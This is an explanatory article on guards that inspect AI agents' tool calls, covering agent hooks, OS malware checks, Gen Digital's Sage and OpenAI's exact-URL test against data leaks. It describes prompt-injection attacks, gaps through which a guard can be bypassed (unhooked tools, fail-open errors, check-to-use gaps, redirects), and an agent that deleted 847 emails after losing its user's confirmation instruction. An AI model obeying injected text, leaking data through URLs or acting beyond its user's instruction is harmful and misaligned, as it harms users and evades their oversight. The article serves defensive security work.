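# Checking files, scripts and links before an AI agent downloads or runs them

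## How a check before an agent's action works

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a file editor. Each request, for example to run a command or fetch a URL, is a tool call. The program around the model carries out the call, often with all of the user's permissions. A wrong call can therefore delete a directory or run a stranger's code before anyone has reviewed the call.

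A guard is software outside the model that examines a tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It checks the call's artifacts, which are the things the call names or carries that software can inspect, such as a URL, file, command or package. It tries to detect the payload, the part of a file, script or text that does the harm.

A guard checks tool calls through a hook, a point in the agent program where outside software can inspect a call and stop it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the hook runs after the model writes a call and before the program executes it. The guard receives the tool's name and input as structured text and returns a decision.

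### One request and the calls it causes

Suppose a user types "set up this project" and the agent starts by opening the project's web page to find the instructions. The hook passes the guard only the URL, because the page's text has not been downloaded yet. To check the text, a guard needs another hook that runs after the tool has finished, which Claude Code also offers. The text matters because it may contain a prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or tool result meant to make the agent obey someone other than its user. A simple example would be a line on the setup page telling the agent to install an extra tool. If the guard had approved the fetch, the effects of that line would then appear in the agent's later calls.

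When a web page recommends an installer script, an agent may try to download it with a shell command. Before the command runs, the guard can examine the command, the URL in it and where the file will be saved, but not the script's contents, which are still on the server. If the agent had written the script with its file-writing tool, the call would have included the full text.

In an example from Cursor's *Hooks*, the reference page for an AI code editor, the guard receives the command `npm install` and the working directory, but no package names. The package manager npm reads the names from a file in the project, so a guard has to open that file to check the packages, and those packages may bring in others. A guard can also narrow an action instead of stopping it. In Cursor's example, the hook returns a changed command, `npm ci`, which installs the exact versions recorded in the project's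 lock file.

Last, the agent runs the installer. The script is on the disk, so the guard can read all of it first, but this may be the last chance to check it. Hooks run when the agent makes a tool call, and a running script can download another program or edit a settings file without one. For instance, Anthropic notes that a hook on Claude Code's file-editing tools does not run when a shell command rewrites the same file.

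Some material reaches the agent without passing through a hook. When a Claude Code user names a file with an @ sign, the program by default puts the file's contents straight into the prompt, and no hook on file reading runs. Hooks can also miss some tool calls. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* page for its coding agent Codex described the hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary". The hook intercepted only simple shell calls and no web searches, and the agent could often do equivalent work through a different tool.

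### The checks that operating systems already make

Antivirus programs have long compared files with signatures, patterns that analysts draw from malware they have studied. XProtect, the scanner built into macOS, still works this way. According to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*, it checks an app when the app is first launched, when any of the app's files change, and when Apple updates the signatures.

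Later systems added a record of where a file came from. Windows attaches a hidden label, the Mark of the Web, to a downloaded file. The label holds the security zone of the source (3 stands for the internet). According to Eric Lawrence's blog text/plain (2016), when someone opens a marked program from the Windows desktop, Windows looks up the program's reputation through SmartScreen, passes the file to any installed antivirus scanner, checks the digital signature and asks the user to confirm. Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS* describes a similar routine for software from outside the App Store. Gatekeeper verifies that an identified developer signed the software, that Apple has scanned it for known malware and that nobody has altered it since, then asks the user for approval before opening it for the first time.

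Scripts needed a different check, because a script can assemble its real code while it runs. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how antivirus makers wrote signatures for telltale strings, malware writers disguised the strings, and scanners learned to undo the simpler disguises, so malware writers moved on to harder ones. However heavily a script is disguised, the scripting engine must eventually receive plain code. With AMSI, the host program submits that code to the installed antivirus software before running it. Hosts include PowerShell and the macro system in Microsoft Office, as Lawrence explains in text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024). Of the older checks, AMSI is the closest to an agent hook, because a program pauses before a sensitive operation, calls separate security software and acts on its decision to allow or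 deny the operation.

Much of this checking depends on a browser labeling the download and a person double-clicking it, and an agent working through a shell may involve neither. The downloading program has to write the Windows mark itself, and Lawrence lists the copy of the download tool curl that ships with Windows 11 among the programs that do not. Programs started from the command prompt or PowerShell do not trigger the mark's checks or prompts, even if the mark is present. AMSI still covers the PowerShell code an agent runs, but in June 2026 Microsoft listed Python and Perl as unsupported, and agents write a lot of Python.

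macOS depends less on how a program starts. Since the 2019 release, Catalina, it has checked all software at first launch, including software that another program starts directly, according to WWDC Notes' *Advances in macOS Security*, a set of notes on an Apple developer session. That still leaves the question to the user. A person who has just clicked a download link knows whether they meant to get a program or a document. When an agent chose the file, the person facing the prompt may never have heard of it.

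### What a guard can know

The strongest evidence is a match with something already known. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact bytes, so a file whose hash is on a malware list is almost certainly malware. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so each listed hash covers only one exact file. Signature rules are looser, and Apple says XProtect's can catch variants the company has never seen. If the guard finds no match, this shows only that nobody has listed the object yet. This is true of every novel payload, meaning one that fits no existing signature, rule or reputation record.

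A reputation lookup queries a database of files, addresses or packages already judged good or bad. It can also use weaker signs such as age. Gen Digital's *Sage*, a guard that combines rules with reputation lookups, flags packages that are suspiciously new. Newness alone is weak evidence, since a legitimate library released this morning has no more history than a new malicious one. A good rating can also be withdrawn. Apple issues revocation tickets for apps that it had earlier scanned and passed, and Macs fetch those tickets more often than they fetch new signatures.

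A valid digital signature shows only whose key signed the software and that the software has not changed since. It does not show whether the developer is honest or whether someone stole the key. Signed software can still be malicious, which is why Apple's response to newly found malware includes revoking the developer certificates behind it.

An unknown file's contents are the only evidence about it that is always available. Static analysis, which examines code or a command without running it, can find an instruction to wipe a home directory in a script that nobody has ever reported. However, harmful and harmless code can look the same. Microsoft gives the example of a short script that downloads a web page and runs something from it. A signature for that script would match too many harmless ones, so scanners don't flag it. Many legitimate installers do the same thing, and a malicious one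 may keep its payload on the remote page, where a check that reads only the installer can't find it.

Finally, the check considers whether the action fits what the user asked for. Reading login keys makes sense when the user wants a server connection repaired but looks odd during a project setup. Judging this requires the conversation as well as the call, and the Cursor and Codex hooks both provide the location of the session's transcript, if there is one. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) defines a guard as a function that takes the session so far and the proposed action, and returns a verdict, a risk level, a confidence between 0 and 1 and an explanation. The history means the guard can recognise a chain such as reading a secrets file, encoding it and sending it to a server, where each step alone might pass. Claude Code's auto mode has a model judge each action. Comparing the action with the request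 is less useful when the request is broad. "Set up this project" covers nearly any installation, whether the package is sound or malicious.

### Verdicts and errors

The guard's decision, called its verdict, is to allow the action, ask the user, or deny it. Some designs add other verdicts, such as Yang's "warn", which lets the action run with a notice attached. If several hooks in Claude Code return different verdicts on the same call, "deny" takes priority over "ask", and "ask" over "allow". A hook that returns nothing does not approve the call, which then goes through the program's ordinary permission rules.

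A guard's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. These are shares of different totals, so when dangerous calls are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-positive rate is low. In an invented example, 5 of 1,000 calls are dangerous, and the guard has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 20%. It blocks 4 of the 5 dangerous calls and about 10 of the 995 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten of its alarms are false. A user who gets alarms like that all day will probably start approving the calls without reading them.

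Yang reports that AgentTrust returned the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios. This figure doesn't distinguish needless blocks from missed attacks, since both count equally as errors. The "ask" verdict also makes errors harder to count, because an evaluator has to decide whether asking the user about a harmless command is an error.

Guards also break down. A guard is fail-open if the action goes ahead when the guard itself fails, and fail-closed if the action stops. Three agent programs, as their makers documented them between September and November 2026, differ both on this and on what becomes of "ask":

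| Program | Hook returns "ask" | Hook crashes | Hook times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User gets a prompt | Call usually goes ahead, unless the hook's settings say to block | Same as for a crash |
| GitHub Copilot | User gets a prompt; the cloud agent denies the call | Call denied for a local command hook; goes ahead for a web-based hook | Call goes ahead |
| Cursor | Accepted but not enforced in the general pre-tool hook | Call goes ahead, unless the hook's settings say to block | Same as for a crash |

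In the first and second programs, "goes ahead" means that the call returns to the normal permission rules, which may still stop it. In May 2026, Codex did not support "ask". It reported an error and continued the call. If a guard returned "ask" about a suspicious installer, Copilot's cloud agent could therefore stop the installer while Codex could run it.

The argument for failing open is that people abandon a guard that halts their work. GitHub gives a similar reason for its timeout rule, saying that a slow or unreachable hook must not silently block tool calls. The rule applies even to hooks that an administrator has deployed as policy. The drawback is that the agent can keep working without protection. Anthropic warns that if a path in the settings is mistyped, a policy hook never runs, and the only sign is an error notice in the transcript. Yang chose the opposite default for AgentTrust,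 where any internal failure produces a "review" verdict that sends the action to a human or a second policy.

### The gap between check and use

A check can be correct when it is made and out of date by the time the agent acts. Security engineers call the interval in which the checked item can change a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this gap between an agent's successive tool calls. They labelled 56 of 66 multi-step tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work as potentially vulnerable, because one call read something and a later call relied on its staying the same. In the chat tasks, the gap between such calls averaged 1.70 seconds, and combining the two calls into a single operation cut it to 0.07 seconds. Their automatic monitor caught 25% of the risky pairs in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The 56 tasks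 are those where a change could do damage, so the count doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and none of the tasks involved installing software. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes follow-on work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, since a page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

Downloads have a gap between the check and the action because a guard approves an address before the server selects what to send. A similar gap can occur within an operating system. Lawrence's *Mark-of-the-Web* (text/plain, 2022) describes a rare race in which a program opens a new file before the downloader has marked it as coming from the internet. For an agent, an "ask" verdict extends the gap for as long as the user takes to answer.

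The usual remedy is to make the verdict apply only to the exact content that was checked. For the installer, that means downloading it without running it, checking it, and running that copy only if its hash has not changed. Similarly, if a hook rewrites a call that Anthropic's server has already reviewed in auto mode, Claude Code can refuse the new version until the server has reviewed it too. Codex ties the user's trust in each hook to a hash of its definition, so an edited hook stays off until the user reviews it again.

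## Sage: a guard that combines rules with reputation lookups

Sage is a guard for AI agents that work on a user's own computer. Gen Digital, which owns the antivirus brands Norton, Avast and AVG, released it as open-source software on 19 February 2026. Developers can install Sage as a plug-in for an agent program. Gen Digital later built the same engine into its consumer products, and Norton and Avast customers can add it from inside their antivirus software.

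Gen's launch post, *Introducing Sage* (2026), describes two kinds of danger. Outsiders can attack a computer through its agent with malicious links or packages, and an agent can do damage by itself, for example by running a destructive command or exposing a password. *Gen Agent Trust Hub Introduces Agent Detection and Response* (Křoustek, 2026) gives an example of damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and had told her agent to confirm with her before acting on her email. During a long session the program compressed the conversation to save space, the instruction was lost, and the agent deleted 847 emails.

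A guard outside the model keeps its rules however long the session runs, but it still needs a rule that fits the action. As of May 2026, *Threat Rules*, the project's guide to its rule files, lists categories including commands, URLs, sensitive files and credentials, but none for ordinary email.

### From tool call to verdict

The order of the checks below comes from *How It Works*, a page of Gen's project documentation as it stood in April 2026.

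Sage starts when the agent program's hook reports a tool call. In Claude Code, it examined calls to five tools, which run shell commands, fetch web pages, and read, write and edit files. Its coverage was similar in Cursor, OpenClaw and VS Code. Sage did not check calls to tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. The project's April *FAQ* described these checks as planned, and Gen Digital still listed their absence as a limitation in May.

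Next, Sage extracts the artifacts. A shell command that downloads a file yields the command and the URL inside it. A file the agent is about to write yields its path and its text, which may contain URLs or passwords. Each agent program formats its calls differently, so Sage has a small connector for each program and one shared library that holds all the detection code, according to Gen Digital's *Architecture*.

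Sage first looks for the artifact among the user's exceptions, and if it finds a match, it allows the call without running any checks. Users create exceptions by choosing "Allow always" in a prompt or by writing them into a settings file, where one entry can cover a program, a website, a file path or a text pattern. Because exceptions come first, a broad one switches off a lot of protection. An example in the project's *FAQ* exempts `rm`, the command that deletes files, even though Norton's *FAQ* uses the deletion of a whole home directory as its example of what the local rules catch.

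If no exception applies, Sage checks its cache for an earlier verdict on the same artifact. Reusing a verdict avoids a repeated lookup but lengthens the time between check and use. Cached verdicts expire after a set period, which limits that time.

Local rules come next. Each rule is a text pattern with labels for the kind of artifact it applies to, how severe the threat is, how confident Gen is in the rule, and whether a match should block the call, require approval or only be logged. Gen can set an expiry date for a rule or revoke it without deleting it. Some rules target attempts to disable Sage itself.

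Sage then sends the URLs to Gen's reputation service, which checks them against known malware, phishing and scam addresses. When a command installs packages, or the agent edits the file that lists a project's packages, Sage also checks whether the packages exist, how old they are and whether Gen's file service has a record of their hashes.

Finally, a decision engine combines the results into one verdict, saves it in the cache and writes an entry to a log on the user's computer. The entry includes the signals behind the verdict, so the user can later see which rule or lookup stopped a call.

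None of these steps compares the call with the conversation that led to it. Křoustek argues that a guard on the user's machine can distinguish a legitimate deletion from a compromised agent's attempt to hide its activity because, unlike a remote service, it can use the prompt history and the agent's earlier actions. Sage is in the right place to do this, but the steps in the April documentation check one call at a time.

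### Confidence scores and sensitivity

The confidence score determines whether a suspicious match leads to a question or a block. Users choose one of three presets, each with its own threshold. A detection above the threshold produces "deny", and one below it produces "ask". Here are the April 2026 thresholds, applied to two invented detections from rules that are set to block:

| Preset | Threshold | Detection with confidence 0.75 | Detection with confidence 0.90 |
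|---|---|---|---|
| Paranoid | 0.70 | Deny | Deny |
| Balanced (default) | 0.85 | Ask | Deny |
| Relaxed | 0.95 | Ask | Ask |

Whoever writes a rule sets its score, and the rule format has no field for a measured rate of dangerous matches. A score of 0.95 therefore does not necessarily mean that 95% of matches are dangerous. The true share would also vary between users, because a pattern that mostly catches attacks on one person's laptop may mostly catch routine maintenance on a system administrator's.

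When checks return different results for the same call, Sage applies the strictest one, so "deny" outranks "ask" and "ask" outranks "allow". Claude Code uses the same order when several hooks return different results. Sage therefore blocks a command that matches a blocking rule with high enough confidence, even if the URL in the command has a good reputation.

Under the same ordering, weak signs do not add up. Suppose an agent installs a very new package with a command that also matches a rule at 0.75. If each sign would lead to "ask" by itself, the two together still lead to "ask", although the combination is more worrying than either sign alone. A guard that added up the evidence could block the call, but it would need better-grounded scores, and its verdicts would be harder to explain to the user.

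An "ask" verdict helps only if the question reaches the user. According to Gen's documentation, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw show their own approval dialog. In OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, the agent relays the question through the conversation, and Gen warns that a prompt injection could trick it into approving the action without the user's consent. The paranoid preset therefore turns every "ask" into a "deny" on OpenCode.

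Norton's product also has three levels, called Selective, Balanced and Strict, but the names don't correspond exactly to Sage's presets. According to Sage's documentation, the balanced preset warns about suspicious actions, whereas Norton's October FAQ describes its Balanced level as blocking "both risky and suspicious actions". Elsewhere in the same FAQ, suspicious actions pause for the user's approval, so a customer can't tell whether they will be blocked or paused.

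### Two blocked downloads

On Sage's product page, Gen Digital shows an agent trying to fetch the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as malware so that people can test their scanners. When the agent calls its fetch tool, Sage extracts the URL and sends it to the reputation service, which identifies it as a malware address. Sage then blocks the call, and a notice in the agent's window lists the severity as critical and the URL check as the source of the verdict.

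Sage doesn't need to inspect the file in this case, because someone has already judged the address. The demonstration shows that the hook, the lookup and the block are connected properly. It is weak evidence about real attacks, since a test address is among the easiest for a security company to list. OpenClaw users can test the command rules in a similar way. ClawHub's *Gen Sage*, the plug-in's page in OpenClaw's registry of extensions, gives a harmless command that Sage should block.

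Gen's launch post gives an example of a script that Sage can block even if nobody has seen the payload before. An agent automating a setup task tries to download a script and run it immediately. People often do this with a single line that passes the output of the download tool `curl` to a shell. Sage extracts the command and the URL, and one of its rules matches that form of command, whatever the script contains. The rule has a confidence of 0.95 and the action "block", so on the default preset Sage denies the call even if the reputation service has no record of the URL. On the relaxed preset, the score equals the threshold, so the result depends on whether the engine blocks at the threshold or only above it.

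This form of command is worth blocking outright because the script goes straight from the network into the shell before a person or a scanner can read it.

However, the rule also matches a lot of legitimate software, because many projects tell users to install them with this kind of line. Gen therefore exempts the sites of some well-known installers. Without the exemption, developers would get false alarms during ordinary setup and might turn the rule off. For the exempted sites, Sage relies on the owners to keep their installers safe, and on the reputation lookup if they fail to.

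### Coverage during 2026

At its launch in February, Sage supported Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw and had more than 200 rules. By July it had more than 300, according to SourcePulse's *sage by gendigitalinc*, a summary page for the project. In May, Gen's list of features also included support for OpenCode, AMSI scanning on Windows, and a small machine-learning model that looks for prompt injections in content the agent has fetched. AMSI scanning gives Sage access to the computer's antivirus software but doesn't work on macOS.

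On 9 April Gen (2026) announced a beta version of the guard, called AI Agent Protection, in Norton 360 for Windows. Three weeks later Gen (2026) added prompt injection defence, scans of the code and files that agents open or create, and checks on plug-ins and skills before use. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that adds an ability to an agent. By 1 June Avast was offering Sage in the free and paid versions of Avast One for Windows, and an Avast page for another region also includes Macs.

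On 28 October, Norton (2026) announced Safe AI, which also covers chat apps such as ChatGPT and Claude. The part that checks an agent's actions is now called Action Shield. Lagonsin (2026), in *Norton launches Safe AI protections for chat tools*, reported that Safe AI was available for Windows and Mac, though Norton's FAQ uses the name Action Shield only in its Windows instructions. On either system, the user has to add protection to each agent program separately, and a new agent's tool calls go unchecked until they do.

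Safe AI also has a feature called Safe Zone, which limits an agent to folders the user has chosen. The rules and lookups have to recognise something about an attack to stop it, but Safe Zone can protect files outside those folders, such as the user's tax records, even from a script that nobody has ever reported. It does not protect the files in the folder where the agent is working.

Sage needs another connector for each new agent program, and it can examine only the calls that the program's hooks report. Křoustek calls for a shared standard for how agents expose their actions to security tools. This would save Gen some work and make it easier for users to find out which calls a guard misses.

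### The argument over failing open

Gen's stated principle is that Sage should never break the agent. After any internal error, such as a damaged settings file, Sage allows the command without a verdict based on evidence. If the reputation service is down or too slow, Sage still checks the command against its local rules.

Failing open can be the better choice. In the invented example from the previous section, 5 of 1,000 calls are dangerous, and the guard misses 1 of them and raises about 10 false alarms. If the guard also breaks down on a random 1% of calls and fails open, the expected number of missed dangerous calls rises from 1 to 1.04. If it fails closed, that number falls to 0.99, but the guard stops about 10 more harmless calls, which roughly doubles the needless interruptions. Most home users would accept the slightly higher risk of failing open to avoid those interruptions.

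That calculation assumes that breakdowns are unrelated to attacks and spread evenly over time. A faulty update could disable the guard for a whole afternoon, and every dangerous call that afternoon would go through. Malformed or unusual input is also more likely than ordinary input to make a checker fail, and attackers produce more of it than ordinary users do. If failures and attacks tend to occur together, failing open would let through far more than the calculated 0.04 dangerous calls.

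Sage's error handling also limits how the agent program can respond to errors. Cursor lets users block a call when a hook crashes, but as of April, Sage's hooks in Cursor and VS Code always reported a normal exit and put the verdict in their response. When Sage catches an error, Cursor therefore receives an ordinary "allow", and the user's crash setting doesn't take effect. A stricter default would require a setting in Sage itself. As a compromise, Sage could return "ask" after an error whenever a person is present to answer, much as AgentTrust sends such cases for review.

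For the same reason, Gen keeps only the local rules running when Sage is offline. Some protection is better than none, and the user can go on working. Of the two examples above, the rule against downloading and running a script needs no connection. The lookup that caught the test file does, and without the lookup Sage could have blocked that fetch only if a local URL pattern matched. Losing lookups matters mainly when the internet works but Gen's service does not, because a computer with no connection can't download anything new.

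### Publishing the rules

Gen's researchers give two reasons for making Sage open source. Agent programs rely on public hooks and community plug-ins, so a closed product would be harder to adopt. There is also no established way to secure agents yet, so Gen wants outsiders to test and improve its approach. The rules are in data files separate from the program code, so people can correct a pattern without knowing how the rest of Sage works. A user who doesn't understand why Sage blocked something can look up the rule and disable only that rule. As of May, users could not add their own rules.

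Attackers can also read the rules and check a command against them before using it. Keeping the rules secret would help only modestly, because anyone can install Sage and see what it blocks. But publishing them makes an attacker's work faster and shows what each pattern misses as well as what it matches.

The reputation data stays on Gen's servers. Using patterns and reputation lookups together is stronger than using either alone. Patterns can stop a new payload that arrives by a familiar method, as with the downloaded script, and lookups can stop a known malicious address even when the command around it looks normal. A new payload that arrives in an ordinary-looking way may get past both.

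### What leaves the user's computer

According to Gen Digital's *Privacy*, the project's account of its data use in April 2026, Sage sent URLs and package hashes for the lookups. At the start of each session, it also sent its version number, some system details and a random installation ID. Whenever it denied a call, it reported which rules had matched, along with the text of the command, the URL or the file path. Sage's product page, however, says that commands, file contents and source code "never leave your machine".

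Sage looks up reputations in a shared database because reports of a malicious site usually come from someone else's computer. Gen says that its reports on denied calls are anonymous and that it uses them to improve detection, not to track users. But the reports include the installation ID, so Gen could link all the reports from one computer even without knowing whose it is.

A URL can be private, for instance when it gives access to a shared document. In March, Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents* described Sage as sending hashes of URLs, which would reveal less, but Gen's April documentation refers to the URLs themselves. The text of a blocked command may be even more sensitive, because Sage looks for commands that expose passwords or keys, and a report that quotes such a command could include the password or key itself.

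In November 2026 ClawHub, the registry that distributes the OpenClaw plug-in, raised this problem. Its *Security audit* marked Sage as suspicious because of two medium-risk findings. One concerned the reports on flagged calls, which Sage sends by default. Sage's code shortens long fields and disguises the name of the home directory, but the scanners found nothing in the code they inspected that removes passwords or keys. The code also labels some reports "suspicious" instead of "deny", which suggests that by then Sage was reporting more than the denied calls described in April.

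The other finding was that Sage uploads entire skill folders for analysis, including any sensitive files in them. It notifies users and proceeds unless they opt out. The scanners confirmed from the code that data can leave the computer by both routes, but they did not try to extract a real secret. Whether a secret leaves depends on what the command or folder contains. ClawHub added that the findings do not establish malicious intent.

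ClawHub had already marked Sage version 0.8.0 as suspicious, with medium confidence, in April. The project's *FAQ* from the same month addresses a separate OpenClaw warning about "potential-exfiltration", meaning that the plug-in might be secretly sending data out. Gen called this warning a false positive. OpenClaw's check triggers whenever one bundle of code both reads files and makes network requests, and Sage reads its settings and separately contacts the reputation service. Any guard with online lookups would probably trigger the same warning.

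That answer doesn't refute the November findings, which trace specific data from a tool call or a skill folder to an outgoing request. Gen also wrote in April that no file content is sent over the network, but this is no longer true of skill folders in the OpenClaw plug-in. The audit did not examine Norton's product. According to Norton's October FAQ, it analyses commands and file contents on the computer and sends only a fingerprint of each skill.

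As of April, users of the open-source version could turn off URL checks, file checks and reports separately. Turning off the URL and file checks removes the evidence Sage used to block the test file, but turning off reports doesn't reduce immediate protection because Sage sends them after it has denied the call.

### Evidence of effectiveness

Gen's two launch posts and Norton's FAQ give no false-positive or false-negative rates for Sage. Křoustek reported more than 1,000 installations by 4 March and included a quotation, without figures, from an unnamed independent researcher who had tested Sage and approved of its "deterministic measures", meaning fixed rules that give the same verdict on the same input.

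Gen's announcement of the Norton beta mentions certifications from the testing organisations AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs, but these apply to Norton's products and services in general. Good results for the virus scanner would be some evidence for the quality of Gen's reputation data, which Sage also uses. They would not measure how many dangerous shell commands the rules miss, or how often Sage interrupts a developer doing something harmless, such as installing a compiler.

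## Checking web addresses: OpenAI's test for links already public

Sage's URL lookups deal with what a website may send to the agent, such as malware, a fake login page or a prompt injection. Opening a link also sends the whole URL to the website. If the agent composed that URL, it may contain an email address or a document title from the user's conversation. A reputation lookup doesn't detect this, because the site that receives the data may have no bad record. In January 2026, OpenAI described a separate test for outgoing data.

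### How a reputation lookup works

Google Safe Browsing is a reputation service built into Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Google also uses it to detect suspicious links in Gemini, its AI assistant. Google's *Real Time Mode*, part of the specification for version 5 of the service, describes the steps of a lookup.

The program making the check first derives several expressions from the URL. For the invented page `shop.example/sale/shoes`, these would include the full address, the `sale` folder and the whole site. One entry on a threat list can therefore cover every page of a site. This helps because criminals may advertise one phishing site through thousands of customised URLs, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports of phishing.

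Next, the program computes a hash of each expression and compares the hashes with a stored list of sites that are probably harmless. If any hash is on that list, the program checks only the threat lists stored on the computer. Otherwise it sends Google the first four bytes of each hash, unless it already has a recent answer. Google returns every full hash on its threat lists that begins with those bytes, and the program looks for its own hashes among them. The result is UNSAFE if it finds a match and SAFE if it doesn't.

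Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, and many URLs share each value, so Google can't tell from the bytes alone which page the user is opening. Google recommends this kind of lookup when the URL needs to stay confidential. Sage, by contrast, was sending complete URLs in April.

SAFE means only that Google has not listed the URL or the site. If the connection fails, the program falls back on the lists stored on the computer, which may be less current. Some programs use the stored lists for every check and contact the server only when they find a possible match, as described in Google's *Local List Mode*. A site that Google added to its lists after the last download therefore passes.

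### New and short-lived sites

KnowBe4's *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes* quotes Google's reason for introducing real-time checks. Google had found that the average malicious site lasted under ten minutes, while browsers updated their stored lists every 30 to 60 minutes. It expected real-time checks to block 25% more phishing attempts. These checks remove the wait between Google listing a site and the browser's next update, but Google still has to find the site first.

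In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured that delay. Over five months, they took 286,237 phishing URLs from APWG's feed and visited each one every 30 minutes until it stopped responding. Half of the sites were gone within 5.46 hours of being reported, but a minority lasted for weeks and raised the average lifetime to 54 hours. Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of the URLs, with a median delay of 5.8 hours and an average of 4.5 days.

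The study's most quoted figure is that 83.93% of phishing sites were down before Safe Browsing detected them. The paper describes this figure both as the share of detections that came after a site had gone down and as the share of takedowns that came before the average detection time of 108.73 hours. The second reading is much less damaging to Google, because a small number of very late listings raised that average. The researchers also collected Google's entries through an older interface, so current real-time lookups may do better. Even so, only 18.4% of these URLs appeared in the Safe Browsing data during the study.

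*INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains registered for malicious purposes, found different lifetimes. Its researchers reported 768 phishing domains to their registrars. Those domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average, and domains the researchers had not reported stayed up for 61. The registrars may already have been receiving the same warnings from other sources. *INFERMAL* measures whole domains, whereas Lee and colleagues measure individual URLs from when a report reaches APWG, so the figures can't be combined into one typical lifetime. In both studies, though, many sites disappear within hours.

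More recent data also show large gaps in blocklist coverage. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) ran an AI investigator on a live stream of URLs from 1 to 28 October 2026. It identified 4,042 new scam sites, at least 71% of which were missing from all four blocklists the researchers checked. Because one system found all these sites, the percentage may be different for scam sites in general. The study covers kinds of fraud that the phishing studies leave out, such as fake shops and false job offers, which could deceive an agent that buys things or fills in applications for its user.

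The lists also have to keep up with many sites. APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2026, including 425,808 in June, the highest monthly total since April 2023. All these studies concern sites that deceive people. A page written to mislead an agent might not ask for a password or contain malware, so its absence from a phishing list would be even weaker evidence that the agent can safely read it.

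### Redirects and pages that change

A redirect sends a visitor from one URL to another, so the agent may not end up at the address a guard checked. Lee and colleagues found that Safe Browsing was about eight times less likely to detect phishing URLs that used redirects. Of the 1,994 groups of such URLs they identified, Safe Browsing detected 189, and it listed the final destination in only 29 of those. To determine what the agent will receive, a guard has to check every address along the way, including the last.

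The page at a fixed URL can also change. In the same study, sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifespan of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for sites that changed once. The researchers conclude that visual changes help a site evade detection. They may be partly right, but a site that survives for 17 days also has far more time to change.

Some sites show different visitors different pages, a practice called cloaking. A scanner may receive a harmless page while the intended victim gets a fake login form. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one known URL and looks for the whole phishing campaign behind it, including cloaked sites. The system found 77,391 URLs that were not in the researchers' original data. Of these, 80.5% were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines. The paper treats the remaining fifth as evidence of how well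 the sites hide, though some of those URLs may have been harmless.

If a guard fetches a page separately to inspect it, a website that uses cloaking may give the guard and the agent different versions. Inspecting the copy the agent received avoids this problem, but by then the agent has already sent the request, including anything private in the URL.

### Data in the address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how a URL can leak data. Websites commonly record the URLs that visitors request. If a prompt injection causes an agent to put the user's email address into a URL and open it, the website's operator can read the address in those records. The user may see nothing, because the agent can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link, and its written answer can contain nothing suspicious.

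Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, reports that its author told OpenAI in early 2023 about a URL-based data leak in ChatGPT. The author also reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added its first URL check in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025.

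*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why OpenAI checks URLs instead of relying on filters for incoming text. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action through which the agent can do damage. Filters try to block the influence, but OpenAI says they usually miss well-developed attacks, which look like ordinary correspondence. One example from 2025, written as a routine work email, succeeded in half of the tests with a particular user request. Restricting the action can still prevent a leak after the agent has been fooled.

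### Why a list of trusted domains was not enough

OpenAI gives two reasons why it is not enough to let an agent open links only on well-known websites. Many legitimate sites support redirects, so a link can start on a trusted domain and forward the agent, along with the data, to a site that an attacker controls. A strict list would also exclude much of the web that people use, and the frequent warnings could teach them to click through without reading.

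Reputable domains pose a further problem when strangers can publish on them. In Lee and colleagues' study of how 90,356 phishing domains went offline, about 45% of the domains were on web-hosting services such as Wix. If a list of trusted sites included a whole hosting service, the agent could send data to any of that service's customers.

OpenAI therefore tests the exact URL. An independent crawler, a program that scans public web pages much as a search engine does, records the URLs it finds. When an agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, OpenAI looks for the same URL in the crawler's index. The argument for trusting a match runs as follows:

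1. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. A URL in its index therefore existed on the public web independently of the present conversation.
3. A URL that the agent has composed from private details depends on the conversation, so the crawler is unlikely to have recorded exactly the same one.
4. If the agent automatically fetches only exact matches, it is unlikely to send the user's private data inside a URL.

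The first premise depends on how OpenAI runs the crawler. If URLs from users' chats entered the index, a URL containing someone's private data could later count as public, and a match would no longer show that the URL was independent of the conversation.

Even if the second premise is true, a public URL can still expose something private. *The Silent Spill* (2026) studies URLs that give anyone direct access to private objects, such as an invoice whose link includes an access code. A crawler could record such a link if someone had posted it publicly. OpenAI's argument still holds, because opening the link would reveal nothing new from the user's conversation, but the agent might read a document that its owner never meant to publish.

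The match has to be exact because of the third premise. Adding the user's email address to the end of a public URL produces a different URL, which the crawler has probably never seen, even though the domain is the same. Exact matching also deals with much of the redirect problem, because a forwarding link on a trusted site that contains private data is new as a whole and fails the test. OpenAI is suitably cautious in concluding that a public URL is "much less likely" to contain the user's data.

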